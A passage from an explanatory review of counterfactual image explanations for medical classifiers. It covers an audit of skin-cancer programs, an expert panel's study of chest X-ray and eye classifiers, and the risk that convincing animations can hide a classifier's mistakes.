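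The written descriptions are better evidence. People in the saliency groups often named organs or regions, while the counterfactual group more often mentioned cloudiness. However, the scoring assumes that the classifier used cloudiness, since cloudiness defined the label. Mertes and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest when, as here, the important feature is a texture rather than an object in a particular place. They also warn that their generators exaggerate the change, which may suit beginners better than doctors.

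### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

Participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues judged a classifier from 50 images, and those in the GANterfactual study judged one from 12 X-rays. An audit can combine experts' observations from thousands of images. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it, including two smartphone apps for consumers. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, in 2023 under the title *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

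For each program, the researchers trained two generators, one for ordinary photographs and one for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. The method was an improved version of Progressive Exaggeration. The audit then worked as follows:

1. From each image, generate one version that the program calls benign and another that it calls malignant.
2. Discard pairs that miss their target or contain visible artefacts.
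3. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who don't know which version is which.
4. Have each dermatologist say which version looks more like melanoma and describe, in her own words, how the two differ.
5. Count how often each difference appears, and in which direction.

Comparing two generated versions of an image is safer than comparing one with the original. A change that the generator makes to every image will appear in both versions, so viewers won't mistake it for a reason behind the classifier's answer.

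Darker pigment in the mark was the most common difference for all five programs, and it usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. On dermoscopic images, a type that was not in its training data, darker pigment pushed ModelDerm's answer away from melanoma. Several programs also responded to irregular pigment patterns or the number of colours, which dermatologists use too.

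Some of the programs also responded to features outside the mark, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently shifted the output towards "malignant". DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the programs were responding to skin tone or to lighting, since the generators may change both together. Either would be a concern for patients with dark skin.

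The researchers confirmed the effect of the pink tint without a generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 real dermoscopic images and running all five programs again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's output by up to 0.17, towards benign, and moved the output of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant. Both shifts matched the directions the dermatologists had recorded. Most other features were not checked this way, because no tool could reliably add or remove, for instance, an irregular pigment pattern without changing something else.

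The count of differences is only a rough guide to their importance. The classifier may react strongly to a change that dermatologists barely notice, and the generator may draw some features more readily than others. The dermatologists could also miss patterns they have no words for.

### Asking a panel why a feature matters

A dermatologist can say that an image became pinker, but pinkness may predict a disease because of how clinics took their photographs. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, therefore brought clinicians together with engineers and social scientists. They used StylEx, which changes one attribute at a time, on eight classifiers of chest X-rays and photographs of the front and back of the eye. The clinicians described each change first, and then the social scientists commented. Everyone reviewed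 the notes alone before discussing them as a group.

Some attributes were familiar signs of disease. A larger left side of the heart raised the "abnormal" score of an X-ray, and spokes in the lens raised the score for cataract. Others suggested faults in the data:

- **Eyeliner:** Thicker eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin. The attribute was also associated with a higher score for female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was partly detecting who wears make-up.
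- **Exposure:** The brightness of a chest X-ray affected the "abnormal" score. The panel suggested that sicker patients more often have X-rays taken at the bedside, where exposure varies more. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, linking abnormality to overexposed images in its results and to underexposed ones in its abstract.
- **A ring around the cornea:** A thicker ring, which is a sign of age, lowered the score for poor control of blood sugar. The medical experts had expected the opposite. Researchers who knew the data pointed out that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this.

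The panel's explanations have less support than the colour result in the skin audit. Lang and colleagues compared them with published research, with the classifiers' other outputs and sometimes with the dataset, but they don't report editing real photographs to check, for example, the effect of eyeliner. They call the explanations hypotheses and say the method can't establish causes. The classifier for poor blood-sugar control had an AUC of only 0.70. Paler eyelid margins also raised its score, and the panel tentatively linked this to blocked oil glands.

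The way the attributes were selected may also have hidden some faults. The panel didn't have time to discuss every attribute, so one expert in each field chose some beforehand, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. An implausible change may be a generator error, but it may also be the best sign that a classifier has learned something it shouldn't. No expert could explain some of the clearly visible changes. Lang and colleagues recommend the method for studying models and datasets, not for explaining an individual patient's result in a clinic.

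### Newer studies mostly test realism

Studies of medical counterfactuals from 2025 and 2026 have often asked experts whether the images look real. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues asked eye doctors and AI researchers to pick the generated image out of a group. The participants could not do so reliably for photographs of the back of the eye, but they beat chance on cross-sectional scans of the retina. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists assessed 100 generated mammograms. In a separate blind review, both real and generated images often received middling marks for realism.

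Neither result shows whether the images taught anyone what a classifier uses. Kelly and colleagues, whose method isn't designed to produce realistic images, leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

A laboratory study published in April 2026 measured understanding, though its counterfactuals changed listed features rather than images. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 non-experts one of three interfaces, in which the search settings were fixed, varied at random, or chosen by the user. Objective understanding did not differ between the groups, but people with fixed settings believed they had understood the most. Those who controlled the search reported the most mental effort and frustration. Giving doctors sliders to steer a latent search may therefore demand more effort from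 them without improving their understanding.

### When the image is convincing and the classifier is wrong

People gain most from these maps when the classifier relies on something they can recognise as wrong. When they see a port shrink or eyeliner thicken, they can name the fault, which they might not be able to do from a saliency map over the same area. Experts who compare many pairs can also learn whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and can then test some of those features on real images.

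People find it much harder to notice when a classifier uses the right feature but misjudges it. Suppose it classifies a normal heart as enlarged. The search lowers the score by shrinking the heart, and the animation looks much as it would for a patient whose heart really is enlarged. The doctor sees that the classifier responds to the heart, as it should, and may take this as evidence that the heart is enlarged. A better decoder makes the animation more persuasive but doesn't correct the classifier's mistake.

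The direct evidence for this harm is weak. The results from Cohen and colleagues are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.09 points in confidence for false predictions to a rise of about 0.17. Other results show that people's trust in a classifier can fail to match its accuracy. In the GANterfactual study, counterfactuals produced more trust than LRP did, although the classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays that participants saw. In the skin audit, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other programs were better at identifying melanoma. Recognising a fault may not stop people from accepting a classifier. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

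For the patient with the normal heart, the doctor could catch the error without a map by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest on the original X-ray.
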